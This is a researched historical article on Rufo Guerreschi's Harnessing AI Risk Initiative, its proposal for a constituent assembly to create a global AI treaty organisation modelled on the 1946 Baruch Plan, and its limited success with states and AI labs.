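# The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative and the Origins of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI

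## The Trustless Computing Association and its turn to AI in 2023

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative was a 2023–2024 campaign for a global treaty on artificial intelligence. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and entrepreneur, ran it from the Trustless Computing Association, a small Geneva non-profit he had founded. He wanted a handful of smaller states to convene an assembly that would draft the charter of a new international organisation for AI and decide by majority vote, much as delegates from the American states drafted the US Constitution in 1787. The assembly never met. In July 2024 the Association announced a group of non-governmental organisations, the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, to take over the campaign's aims, and the Coalition launched that December. It is named after the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority.

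Most of what is known about the campaign's origins comes from the Association's own web pages, which give different dates for its start. Only a few outside documents help establish the correct date.

### From online democracy to secure phones

According to the Trustless Computing Association's *Our Journey*, Guerreschi began in 2000 at the World Citizen Foundation in New York, where he spent six months as deputy to Troy Davis. Davis's father, Garry, had interrupted the UN General Assembly in 1948 to call for a world constituent assembly, a body of delegates who would draft the founding charter of a new political order. Guerreschi adopted that aim and hoped the internet would make it feasible. He had therefore supported this remedy for more than twenty years when he proposed it for AI in 2023.

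In 2004 Guerreschi founded Participatory Technologies, which supplied open-source software for online participation to political organisations on three continents. The Telematics Freedom Foundation followed in 2007, with a statute that required it to hand its governance to the users of its platform once they numbered 10,000. Its main project addressed the problem that users can read published open-source code but cannot tell whether the operator's server is running that same code. Guerreschi's solution was to put five citizens, acting somewhat like a jury, in charge of access to the server room.

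Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about mass surveillance persuaded him that this fell well short, since processors, random number generators and even technical standards might be compromised from the start. The Association dates from 2015 and was called Open Media Cluster until 2018, according to its *Main Publications and Research Documents* page. In its first year it held a conference in Brussels called Free and Safe in Cyberspace. By mid-2023 it had held eleven of these, with more than 120 participants by its own count.

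The Trustless Computing Association's *Trustless Computing Paradigms* defines a trustless system as one whose users need not take any organisation, technology or person on trust in advance. Engineers would publish the designs of all critical software and hardware, and more complex components would need more expert review. Five randomly chosen citizens would have to be present whenever anyone entered a server room, and five trained witnesses would watch the critical phases of chip fabrication. The server rooms would be in three countries from different military alliances. The model is a well-run election, in which an ordinary voter cannot check every ballot but can understand why cheating would be hard.

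Two better-known ideas have similar names. "Zero trust" security means that a network verifies each user and device instead of assuming that insiders are safe. The Association accepted that principle and wanted to extend it to the equipment that does the verifying and to that equipment's whole supply chain. Blockchain enthusiasts also call their systems trustless. The Association disputed this because users still have to trust a blockchain's dominant players and the wallet that stores their keys.

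The design included a way for police to obtain a suspect's data. The Association held that powerful states secretly weaken all commercial security because they lack a legitimate way to obtain such data. A citizen jury and a legal expert would check domestic court orders, and a board of fifteen jurists would vet foreign requests. Many cryptographers reject any such arrangement because a stored key gives attackers something else to steal.

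The Trustless Computing Certification Body was to write these rules and certify products that met them. The Trustless Computing Association planned to establish it in Geneva on 24 June 2021, at the eighth conference, and the Association's *Traction with nation states* page records that participants finalised the body's statute and principles there. The first product would be Seevik Net, a device two millimetres thick that a diplomat could carry in a wallet or fix to the back of a phone. The Association built a proof-of-concept version. The certification body still had no founding members by October 2024, when the Association's *Trustless Computing Certification Body* page treated the selection of the first partners, at an average of two million Swiss francs each, as a future step.

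### March or June 2023

On 16 March 2023, Guerreschi was still presenting phones, in a talk on secure mobile communication for officials, journalists and other likely targets of hacking. The agenda entry, ITU's *Introduction to the Trustless Computing Certification Body and Seevik Net Initiative* (2023), is on the website of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. It mentions AI only in its topic tags and in a phrase about the Association's mission.

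The Association dates what it calls its "pivot" to the same month. It explains that states had hesitated to face up to the insecurity of their own communications, while AI had advanced rapidly and demand had grown for AI systems that people could trust. The Association had planned to sell secure phones first and later adapt the technology for the control systems of critical infrastructure. It now reversed the order, starting with the control systems of advanced AI, the parts that govern access, monitoring and updates. The certification body became the "IT Security Agency", one of three agencies in a much larger proposed organisation.

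The connection is reasonable, because rival powers that sign an AI treaty will need equipment for checking compliance, and channels for negotiating, that neither side suspects the other of having bugged. It also looks as if the association had found few takers for its project and attached it to a more urgent problem, though the two explanations could both be true.

The Trustless Computing Association's publications give different dates for the start of the Initiative. Its *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* (June 2024) puts the launch in March 2023. Its *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* (October 2023) says Guerreschi first presented the proposal on 28 June 2023, at a UN event of the Community of Democracies, and the Association's own history also gives the June date. The first written version of the proposal,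 the Association's *Harnessing AI Risk*, is undated, but it treats events of late June 2023 as recent, so Guerreschi probably wrote it around then. Most likely, Guerreschi changed course in March and went public in June. The ITU agenda makes a public launch before the second half of March unlikely.

The 2023 annual report of the Community of Democracies (2024), an intergovernmental body with its secretariat in Warsaw, independently confirms that the June event took place. It lists a side event in Geneva on 28 June, under the same title that the Association gives, on how states could work together to protect democracy and human rights as AI spreads. Georgia appears to have hosted it, as chair of the organisation's working group on democracy and technology, with Lithuania, Moldova, Poland and the United States among the co-sponsors. The event was held on the margins of a session of the UN Human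 Rights Council, so "at the UN" somewhat overstates its status. The report names no speakers and doesn't mention Guerreschi or the Association, so the evidence for the speech is still the Association's own account.

The Association has also given the membership of the host, the Community of Democracies, as 31, 32 and 40 states on different pages. The Community counted 30 members at the end of 2023, after Moldova joined in July and Panama in November, which suggests it had about 28 on the day of the event. These figures don't show who attended.

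In the June text, Guerreschi dismissed the EU's draft AI Act and proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as far too weak. He called on a few pioneering states, possibly including Switzerland, to meet in Geneva that autumn and settle the rules for electing an assembly. The text also mentions more than fifteen interested states, which bears on later claims of support because those states were interested in the secure-communications body and had not yet been asked about an AI treaty.

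### The Baruch Plan

Guerreschi modelled the new organisation on the Baruch Plan from the first version onward. In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. President Truman asked Dean Acheson, his under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a public administrator, to work out how an international body might control atomic energy. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of that March became the basis of the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the first meeting of the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June.

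Under the plan, an International Atomic Development Authority would hold a monopoly on mining uranium and thorium. It would refine the ores, own the materials, and build and run the nuclear plants. Other countries would promise never to make atomic weapons and would submit to inspection, with sanctions for cheating. On those conditions, the United States would scrap its own bombs and share its technology. Baruch's version also removed the veto of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, so none of them could block the punishment of a violator.

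The Soviet Union objected to having no veto, because the United States and its allies dominated the UN and Moscow could expect to lose important votes. It also wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone discussed controls and inspections, whereas the American offer put controls and inspections first. In December 1946 the Soviet Union declined to endorse the plan. Talks continued until 1948, with little activity after 1947, while both governments continued their weapons programmes. The Soviet Union became a nuclear power in 1949.

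Guerreschi's retelling differs from this history in several places. According to the Association's June text, all UN members would have transferred their nuclear arsenals to a single agency, but only the United States had an arsenal, and the plan was to dispose of it. The Association's October essay presents Baruch as a business leader whose idea Truman took up, which makes him a convenient precedent for a technology executive calling for global control of AI. The essay omits that Truman had commissioned the groundwork from Acheson and Lilienthal. It also describes the Soviet counter-proposal as even more ambitious than Baruch's, without mentioning the Soviet demand that America disarm first.

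The more serious difference is over whether the United States offered the plan in good faith. Guerreschi blamed the arms race on the Soviet refusal, and he was encouraged that the two powers had negotiated over such radical proposals at all. Historians including David Painter and Melvyn Leffler have questioned whether the Baruch Plan was a genuine attempt at cooperation. Bertrand Russell, who at first welcomed it, later wrote that Congress had insisted on clauses it knew the Russians would reject. If these doubts are justified, the negotiations of 1946 are less encouraging than Guerreschi thought.

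It is also unclear whether his remedy addresses the reason the Baruch Plan failed. Guerreschi (2024), in *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, argued that an open constituent assembly would avoid the same outcome. But the Soviet Union refused the plan largely because it expected other states to outvote it, and an assembly that decides by majority gives a wary superpower the same reason to stay away. He gave a partial answer in his October essay, proposing that smaller states begin and that neither the United States nor China could join unless both did. That would protect each from the other's head start, but either could still be outvoted.

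### The October essay and Altman's constitutional convention

In the essay the Association published on 18 October 2023, Guerreschi called for the assembly and criticised others' efforts, mainly the AI Safety Summit that Britain was to hold two weeks later at Bletchley Park. He praised the organisers for putting loss of human control over AI at the centre of the agenda, but objected to the guest list, which he described as "key" nations and Western companies. He argued that states with no say in the safety rules would be less willing to obey them.

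The summit turned out to be somewhat broader than that. The San Juan Daily Star described a gathering of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups, and China attended and signed the closing declaration. But part of the complaint stands, because the British government chose the guests.

Guerreschi preferred the position of the G77, the bloc of developing countries at the UN, which had asked that all countries take part in governing AI. He welcomed similar language in China's new Global AI Governance Initiative but criticised the initiative for offering no detail and ignoring the risk of losing control. The second criticism seems unfair, since the Chinese text includes a call for developers to keep AI under human control.

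Guerreschi's more general complaint was that the UN, the EU and the various "G" groups could not even propose what was needed, because they work by unanimity or allow vetoes. The EU is a poor example, since it passes most of its laws, including the AI Act, by qualified majority. He also argued that individual states outside the two AI superpowers were too weak to act alone, so neutral NGOs and a few willing states had to take the lead, as they had in the 1990s for the International Criminal Court. The conference planned for autumn in the June text had by now moved to March 2024, the first of several delays. Guerreschi hoped for agreement on the assembly's rules by the end of that year and a two-month assembly in Geneva in 2025.

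The essay relied heavily on the authority of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It stated that he had called in March 2023 for a global democratic constituent assembly on AI, similar to the US Constitutional Convention.

Altman's remarks were much more modest. The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4* covers an interview recorded six days after GPT-4's release. Fridman asked how an AI system should behave where people disagree, for instance about what counts as hate speech. Altman described a "dream scenario" in which everyone on earth would deliberate about where to draw the system's boundaries, in "something like the US Constitutional Convention", and developers would then build in the agreed rules. Countries could have their own versions within those limits. He doubted that this was fully achievable, calling it "impractical as stated",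 and wondered what might come close. When Fridman asked whether OpenAI could hand the job over to humanity, Altman said no. He thought that passing it to the UN and accepting the result would not work, and that OpenAI had to stay heavily involved.

Altman made the comparison with 1787 himself, but the Association added the rest of its reading. He was talking about what a product may say and do, and did not propose a treaty, an intergovernmental organisation or a meeting of states. OpenAI's next step fits this narrower sense. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which the company published that May, offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the law.

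The Association had better evidence that Altman favoured something larger. In an interview that Guerreschi quoted in his June text, Altman said that control of OpenAI's board should over time be "democratized to all of humanity", and that people should stop trusting the company if it had not started on this years later. He had also told *The New Yorker* about a plan to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board. Reader Supported News' *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives*, a reposted essay, notes that no such board was ever created.

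Guerreschi made the case again on 28 November 2023, days after OpenAI's board had dismissed and then reinstated Altman. The Trustless Computing Association's *Open Call to OpenAI to join a Global Constituent Assembly for AI* (2023) stretched Altman's podcast remark further, presenting it as a call for an assembly that would set up intergovernmental organisations. It invited OpenAI to merge all its research and capabilities into a publicly controlled global consortium, in return for a share of the revenue and privileged access to the technology. The wording was softer by the following March, when the Association's *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI* stated only that Altman had "also suggested" a convention.

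## The proposed assembly and the organisation it would create

Version 3 of the Trustless Computing Association's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* (2024) is the clearest short statement of why the campaign wanted an assembly. It was a single page that anyone could sign from 23 April to 1 July 2024. Other pages from about the same time describe the procedure and the design of the new organisation.

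### The case for starting with a few states

In the Open Call, the Association extended its complaint about unanimity to summits that end in joint declarations. If everyone must agree, it argued, the most reluctant government decides how far the text can go. The Association expected that one, two or a handful of states and their security agencies would try to control AI by themselves, as they had with nuclear and biological weapons. It thought this would fail even as a safety measure, because dangerous AI would spread more easily than bombs did, and that if it succeeded, a few governments would hold immense power without answering to anyone.

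UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a new global organisation for AI, but the Open Call quotes his reminder that "only member states can create it". The Association believed that the leaders of nearly all states already knew they were powerless on their own, and so had the political will for a treaty and lacked only a good way of making one. A "critical mass of globally diverse states" should therefore design a treaty-making process, and a few states can begin that work without anyone's permission.

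The complaint about existing efforts still holds. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) describes global and regional coordination as "limited and uneven", and computing power, data and talent as heavily concentrated. The claim about political will is weaker. A government that knows it is powerless alone may still prefer a private deal with Washington or Beijing to a joint venture with six other small states. In its secure-phone project, the Association had offered states a detailed procedure for years without signing up a founding member.

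### From seven states to a charter

The process would begin with perhaps seven states from different parts of the world meeting in Geneva to agree on the assembly's mandate and the rules for electing it. In its March 2024 text, the Trustless Computing Association put the number at five to seven and thought it would then be "relatively easy" to attract dozens more. This larger group, the "global Annapolis Convention for AI", would convene the assembly.

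The delegates would work towards a single treaty text and decide by majority or supermajority. Guerreschi and Savio, in *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, proposed that the resulting charter should become binding once 65% of the participating states had ratified it. Other states could join at any stage. The charter would also be reviewed periodically. In 2023 the Trustless Computing Association had suggested a review about every ten years, partly so that states that joined late could change what the founders had written.

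Most of the voting rules appear on the Trustless Computing Association's *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* page from spring 2024. Votes would depend mainly on population and gross domestic product (GDP). The Association defended using GDP by citing the great differences in power between states and the more than three billion people who cannot read or have no internet access. The new organisation would have to bring literacy and internet access to nearly everyone in its member states by a set date, and the influence of GDP would fall to zero as it did so.

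Citizens would directly elect 20% of the delegates, and another 5% would be chosen by lottery. Governments would presumably appoint the remaining 75%. The elections would follow the same procedure in every member state, which would be a difficult condition for the one-party states that the Association also wanted to include.

The United States and China still had to join at the same time, so an application from one would wait for the other's. States that joined early would receive "significant temporary economic and voting advantages".

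Some of these promises conflict. The Trustless Computing Association's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, an entry in a competition run by an American AI-risk non-profit, offers all states equal terms whenever they join, but also offers the AI superpowers substantially more votes if that is needed to bring them in. A small state considering an early application could not tell how long its advantage would last, or how much of it the founders would later trade away.

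Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* traces weighted voting from the commodity organisations of the interwar years to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and notes that developing countries pushed against it in the 1960s and 1970s. Phasing out GDP weighting looks like an attempt to meet their objection, but it gives rich countries a new reason to object.

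### What the weighting could mean for a rich small state

The Association named population and GDP as the main factors but gave no formula for combining them. The figures below are illustrative and use three invented states, each voting as a bloc. Population and GDP count equally in the first year, and only population counts by the end.

| | Population | GDP | Votes at the start | Votes at the end |
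|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 120 million | $200 billion | 35% | 60% |
| State B | 10 million | $800 billion | 22.5% | 5% |
| State C | 70 million | $1,000 billion | 42.5% | 35% |

State A has 60% of the people and 10% of the GDP, which average 35%. At the start, any two states can outvote the third, so B has as much influence as the others despite its smaller share. By the end, A decides everything alone.

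B would lose its influence well before the end of the transition. Once GDP counts for less than a fifth of the formula, A holds more than 50% of the votes, and B's share of about 12% can no longer change any result. A two-thirds rule would stop A from deciding alone, but it wouldn't help B, because A and C together would have enough votes under either weighting and no other pair would.

A real group of seven would probably be less lopsided, unless a country the size of India joined it. Delegates chosen by voters or by lot might also break with their governments. Even so, a rich small state has good reason to hesitate. It would be a natural source of capital, and it might have to help pay for schools and networks that would reduce its own share of the vote once they were completed. The Trustless Computing Association also wanted withdrawal to come "at a very high cost".

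Such a state would be wise to ask for a second requirement before signing, such as that a decision needs a majority of member states as well as a majority of votes. The American states had a similar dispute at the Philadelphia convention in 1787. The less populous states won equal representation in the Senate by five delegations to four, with one divided, while House seats were allocated by population. The Association adopted the convention's majority voting, but its summary of the rules includes no equivalent of the Senate.

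### The AI Safety Agency and the IT Security Agency

The treaty would create one organisation with three agencies. The AI Safety Agency would set global standards and enforce a worldwide ban on developing, training, deploying or researching dangerous AI.

The first version of the proposal, from June 2023, describes enforcement much more explicitly than later summaries do. The agency would coordinate intelligence services and police forces, and extend the kind of surveillance that governments already use against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to cover AI researchers and large data centres. States or firms that persisted with dangerous AI would face severe embargoes, "or even surgical joint military action". It is hard to see how an organisation of seven small states could carry out such threats, though the Association accepted that its safety goals required nearly all the powerful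 states to join eventually.

A ban also needs a way to distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones. In 2023 Guerreschi proposed calling an AI system "human-controllable" if the estimated risk of its causing extinction or a severe catastrophe over the next hundred years was below one in a million, or a similarly small figure agreed by states. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate such a probability. In its later competition entry, the Trustless Computing Association proposed that the new organisation define acceptable levels of risk as one of its first tasks and update them regularly.

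The IT Security Agency, formerly the certification body, would certify secure phones and "Seevik Controls", a hardware and software platform for AI control systems. In 2023 Guerreschi estimated that the infrastructure for secure communications would cost less than 100 million Swiss francs and take under two years, because it would use components that engineers had already tested. The Trustless Computing Association kept a separate neutrality rule for the agency, under which the United States, China and Israel would all have to apply before any of them could join. Israel could therefore have joined the parent organisation at once, but not the agency.

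### The Lab

The Global Public Benefit AI Lab was meant to give states a reason to join before the superpowers did. According to the Trustless Computing Association's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* page, it would be a joint venture of states and technology firms and would aim to lead or co-lead the world in AI that humans can control. Member states and their citizens would share control and receive dividends.

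The Lab would need at least $15 billion, mostly through project finance, in which investors fund a single venture and recover their money from its income. Sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and private investors would supply the capital. Member states and client firms would reassure these investors by signing contracts in advance to license or buy what the Lab produced. Measures such as non-voting shares would limit the investors' influence. The Lab would earn its income by licensing its technology, leasing infrastructure, selling services and certifying other developers' compliance. The Association expected the Lab to be financially independent within three or four years.

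Private AI companies would contribute staff, expertise and some of their intellectual property in return for a share of the revenue and permanent access to the Lab's core technology. They could keep developing and selling their own products within safety limits. The first seven companies, like the first seven states, would get temporary privileges.

In the Trustless Computing Association's *Why should leading AI labs join an open coalition*, Guerreschi argued that these companies could not stay true to their missions under competitive pressure and that their leaders had more or less admitted it. He quoted an interview in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that no single company should decide about human-level AI on humanity's behalf and that "some broad committee somewhere" might manage it. In the same answer, Amodei warned against being "overly constructive and utopian".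 Accepting that a public body should one day oversee advanced AI is a much smaller commitment than handing over intellectual property to a consortium of states that has yet to form.

The supply of chips was a more immediate obstacle. The Association expected shortages and export controls, and hoped to recruit states that host essential suppliers. Its June 2024 essay, *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence, we Urgently Need a "Baruch Plan"*, names Taiwan, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel. With such members the Lab would not have to make everything itself, because the superpowers would depend on it as much as it depended on them. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. China objects to Taiwan's membership of intergovernmental organisations, so recruiting Taiwan, the most valuable supplier, could keep out one of the two countries that the treaty most needed.

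The Lab would work mainly on controllable systems, but the Trustless Computing Association page says the organisation might one day, after wide consultation, relax its safety requirements "or even intentionally unleash a Superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds. It might do so if safety research had advanced far enough, or if someone else was about to release something worse. The June 2024 essay adds that the Lab would have a "sizeable" research programme on superintelligence and might try to build one first, although the essay rates the chance of humans controlling such a system as "exceedingly low".

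The case for this is that, if somebody is going to make that decision, an assembly of states has a better claim to it than a company does. But the organisation would forbid everyone else to do research that it was doing itself, and a government outside it could reasonably regard the Lab as another competitor in the race.

### Whether $15 billion was enough

The Association based its figure on the cost of training large language models, which it expected to grow by 500 to 1,000% a year. It said that several American companies had announced $1 billion training runs for 2024 and that $10 billion runs were likely in 2025. A single $10 billion run would have used up two-thirds of the Lab's money.

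The Association also wrote that the $15 billion would have to grow five- to tenfold every year unless much more efficient methods were found. If the sum was right for 2024, the Lab would have needed between $75 billion and $150 billion in 2025, and between $375 billion and $1.5 trillion in 2026. Both years fall within the three or four years before the Lab was supposed to support itself. In his June 2024 keynote, however, Guerreschi presented a little over $15 billion as the long-term cost of the Lab and the treaty organisation together, which is incompatible with those growth rates.

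Guerreschi later raised his figure for the Lab to "several hundred billion dollars" in *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, a funding appeal from around the turn of 2025.

Investment in 2026 suggests that the original sum was far too small for a lasting lead, though the growth rates were probably too steep. According to the NYU Development Research Institute's *The AI Race Beyond Chips*, MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment vehicle, closed its first fund that July with $49 billion in commitments, more than three times the Lab's entire budget. Weeks later it helped buy a data-centre company valued at roughly $40 billion. These sums show that sovereign investors had the kind of money the Association hoped to raise, but not what a competitive lab would cost, because they pay for infrastructure rather than for training a particular model.

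They probably would not have given it to the Lab. Project finance suits a dam or a toll road, which earns a fairly predictable income for decades, whereas an AI model or a chip may be obsolete in a few years. The Association replied that states had jointly funded the $20 billion ITER reactor without knowing whether nuclear fusion would work or sell, whereas generative AI was already known to do both.

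Governments have so far put much less money into shared AI projects. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reports that Current AI, a foundation backed by France, other countries, companies and philanthropists, started with $400 million and hoped to reach $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI makes grants and does not try to build the world's best models.

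### Annapolis and Philadelphia

The Association's main argument that the assembly was realistic was that something like it had worked before. In its account, which gets several steps wrong, two American states invited three others to Annapolis in 1786, and the five designed a convention. The convention then adopted a constitution by simple majority, to take effect once nine of the thirteen state legislatures had approved it.

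Virginia had invited all the states to Annapolis to discuss trade. Nine states appointed delegates, but only twelve men from five states took part. In their report, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Annapolis Convention Resolution*, they explained that they thought it unwise to proceed with "so partial and defective a representation" and called for a meeting of all the states in Philadelphia the following May. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Annapolis Convention of 1786* also cites the absence of eight states as a reason for the larger convention.

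Five of the thirteen states thus considered themselves too few, whereas the Initiative wanted to begin with seven of more than 190. Its seven states would not write the treaty either, but they would write the assembly's mandate and election rules, which would give them a large part of the power. The delegates at Philadelphia, by contrast, drew up their own rules of procedure after they arrived.

The Philadelphia convention settled disputed clauses by majority, with one vote for each state delegation. But the final text, as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, closes by recording "the Unanimous Consent of the States present", although Rhode Island had stayed away and three of the delegates present refused to sign. Specially elected conventions in each state, rather than the legislatures, then decided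 whether to approve the Constitution.

The history of ratification helps the Initiative most, because a group of states began without the rest and the others followed. The Annapolis report had called for every state legislature to confirm any changes, but the Philadelphia delegates dropped that requirement so that nine states could go ahead. Annenberg Classroom's *Article VII* records that New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify, in June 1788, and that the new Congress met in March 1789 with North Carolina and Rhode Island still outside. North Carolina ratified later that year and Rhode Island in 1790.

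The US Constitution took effect only "between the States so ratifying the Same". Rhode Island's absence did the other states little harm, but a country that stays outside an AI treaty and builds a dangerous system could harm everyone. The 65% threshold that Guerreschi and Savio proposed does not solve this problem. If it worked like the American rule, states that refused to ratify would not be bound. If it bound participants against their will, it would go beyond the American precedent, and few governments would send delegates.

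The American states were also much closer to union when they started. They already shared a congress and had just won a war together, and most of their citizens spoke the same language. Their delegates were replacing a weak common government, while the Initiative's states, chosen for their diversity, would have none to replace. The Americans had also recently been through Shays's Rebellion, an uprising in Massachusetts that the federal government had been unable to help put down. The UW–Madison Pressbooks' *The Annapolis Convention Resolution* attributes the momentum for reform partly to that rebellion.

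The Initiative replied that the scale of the risk would supply the motive. The Open Call compares AI to nuclear technology after Hiroshima and describes the danger as a "unique opportunity" to build institutions that would otherwise be out of reach. Guerreschi added in his keynote that the world need not wait for an AI disaster. He argued that the Baruch Plan owed less to Hiroshima than to scientists who foresaw how far nuclear weapons would spread and how much more powerful they would become.

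This explains why a government might make a bold proposal, but in 1946 the same fears did not produce an agreement. Fear can also push states to compete. In the June 2024 essay, the Trustless Computing Association asked readers to imagine running national security for China or the United States and to consider whether they wouldn't "also charge ahead". Smaller states cannot join that race, so the risk gives them a clearer reason to cooperate. The Association also offered extra votes and a share of the Lab's income to the first seven states.

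## What the campaign achieved with states, experts and funders

On 19 March 2024 the Trustless Computing Association wrote that it was "close to" gathering the five to seven states it needed. On 3 April, Guerreschi admitted defeat in the association's *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger*. He reported varying degrees of interest from seven states and three of the top five American AI labs, but he had been unable to persuade any of them to attend the planned Geneva summit or join the Initiative, "except for one small state", which he did not name.

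The campaign was running again within three weeks, and its later pages present the same contacts as signs of momentum.

### The summit in Geneva

The summit was supposed to serve the same purpose as the Annapolis Convention, with a first group of states agreeing on how to set up the assembly. The Association changed the summit's date four times.

| When the Association gave the date | Planned date | What followed |
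|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Autumn 2023 | Postponed by October |
| October 2023 | March 2024 | Postponed by mid-February |
| February and March 2024 | June 2024, later given as 12–13 June | A smaller event in Italy on 12 June |
| April 2024 | November 2024 | Postponed |
| Around the turn of 2025 | Spring 2025 | No known record of a summit |

The June date first appears in an essay of 13 February, *Can OpenAI's "$7 trillion plan" become the seed of a global, federal* (Guerreschi, 2024). The November date had some circulation outside the Association. The Millennium Project, a futurist organisation whose head was to speak in Italy, repeated it in a notice, *Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit* (2024).

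The November summit almost certainly did not take place. Guerreschi seems to have stopped advertising it by late September. *Prospects for a Global, Safe, Democratic and Federal Governance of AI* (Rotary Club Genève International, 2024), the listing for a talk he gave in Geneva on 26 September, describes the successor coalition at length but does not mention a summit due in the same city within weeks. The best evidence is the funding appeal he posted around the turn of the year, which still calls the spring 2025 meeting the "1st" summit. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025), which he posted on the online forum LessWrong in January, mentions no summit, past or future.

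The Association counted 39 individuals and 13 organisations as confirmed speakers for Geneva. It had held eleven conferences of experts before and could presumably have held another on any of the planned dates, but experts could not adopt election rules on behalf of governments.

### Talks with missions and AI labs

According to the Trustless Computing Association, it held consultations in March 2024 with four states' missions to the UN in Geneva. Three ambassadors took part, along with specialists in AI and digital technology. The states were in Africa and South America and together had 120 million people, a GDP of $1.4 trillion and sovereign wealth funds worth $130 billion. The Association was in contact with three more delegations, which probably explains the figure of seven states in the April post. In early April, the Geneva ambassador of a regional organisation with dozens of member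 states sent it a letter expressing interest. The Association named neither the states nor the organisation, and no outside source confirms the contacts.

The economic figures describe the countries, not anything they offered. The pitch made sense on paper, since the Lab's full $15 billion would have been about 12% of those sovereign funds. But the countries' missions in Geneva do not manage the funds, and the Association did not report talking to anyone who did.

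Meetings of this kind are fairly easy to get. Missions in Geneva routinely hear from organisations with proposals, and an ambassador who listens to a proposal has not agreed to anything. A letter of interest counts for somewhat more because an official has put it in writing, but the envoy of a regional organisation cannot decide for its members whether they will join a new organisation. A commitment would have required a government to accept some burden or risk, for example by publicly naming itself as a founder, paying a membership fee or sending delegates with instructions to negotiate the assembly's rules. Even those steps would have come well before any treaty obligation, since an ambassador normally needs specific authority from the capital to sign a treaty, and most treaties of this importance also need ratification at home.

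The one small state may have gone further than the others, beyond expressing interest. Guerreschi's wording leaves it unclear whether the state agreed to attend the summit or to join the Initiative, and there is no public record of either. *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* (Guerreschi, 2024), which announced the successor coalition later in 2024, described a group of NGOs "and then states" but named no state. In the later funding appeal, Guerreschi cited the interest of 15 states as part of his track record, but those states were from the secure-communications project, and he did not mention the seven from the AI campaign.

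The talks with AI companies began in December 2023, just after the Trustless Computing Association's open letter to OpenAI. The Association predicted in the letter that joining the Lab would substantially raise OpenAI's market value, because long-term licensing contracts with member states would secure the company's share of the revenue.

That depended on the Initiative first attracting enough states and enough labs. The states would supply the contracts that made the offer worthwhile for a company, and the companies much of the technology that made the Lab worthwhile for a state. Each side had good reason to wait for the other, and the Association had no money of its own to get either started.

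In February 2024, the press reported that OpenAI wanted to raise as much as $7 trillion for chips, energy and data centres. Guerreschi responded by proposing to use the Initiative to bring such a plan under worldwide democratic control. The same week, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI asked Altman what he would do in the minister's place, and Altman said he would host a one-day conference on creating an "IAEA for AI". Asked how a wider system of global governance might come about, he said "it is not up to us, but we have ideas". Guerreschi took this as an invitation to states and NGOs to go ahead, though it could equally have been a polite way of leaving the work to others.

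In June the Association was still trying to persuade the companies. The Trustless Computing Association's *Why should leading AI labs join an open coalition of states* names no company that had joined. It concedes that the labs could not create a global authority themselves, because they were private firms tied to their home country's interests. It also quotes the answer Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, gave when asked about Google's possible control of human-level AI. He said they would see "in five or ten years" how the technology had developed and what condition institutions like the UN were in, which fell well short of agreeing to pool research with a consortium of states in 2024.

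The Association did not identify the three companies it had spoken to, or say how senior its contacts were.

### Forty signatures

The campaign restarted on 23 April 2024 as the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, which a different body replaced later that year. In *Launch of the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, Guerreschi (2024) wrote that the coalition's main goal was to attract a critical mass of states. In the meantime, anyone could join by signing the Open Call.

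The archived *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, 2024) lists 40 individuals. Its heading for organisations has nothing under it, although 13 organisations had supposedly agreed to speak at the summit. Several of the individuals led organisations but are listed as individual members.

Prominent signatories included Richard Falk, an emeritus professor at Princeton; Elisabetta Trenta, a former Italian defence minister; and Philipp Amann, a former head of strategy at Europol's cybercrime centre. Half of the 40 signatories are listed without a position or affiliation. At least seven already had close ties to the Association: its two full-time workers, three of its advisers, an earlier donor, and Roberto Savio, who had written the Annapolis essay with Guerreschi. None of the 40 is described as a serving minister or diplomat.

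People who signed agreed with the text and promised to promote the Coalition "within their possibilities and abilities", but they could leave at any time. Under the terms, membership carried no legal obligation and the Coalition had no legal status. A state that joined on these terms would have given the campaign useful publicity, but it would not have been bound to attend the assembly or accept its results.

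### The Pre-Summit in Manduria

The only event that took place was a two-hour discussion on 12 June 2024, the first of the two days once intended for the Geneva summit. The Association had planned it as an online conference. On 23 May, *Announcing our Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit along the G7 Summit in Italy* (Guerreschi, 2024) presented it as an event alongside the G7 summit. Some people took part online and others met at Masseria Cuturi, an estate in Manduria in southern Italy that the Association described as the venue of a G7 side event. The G7 leaders met elsewhere in the region, starting the next day.

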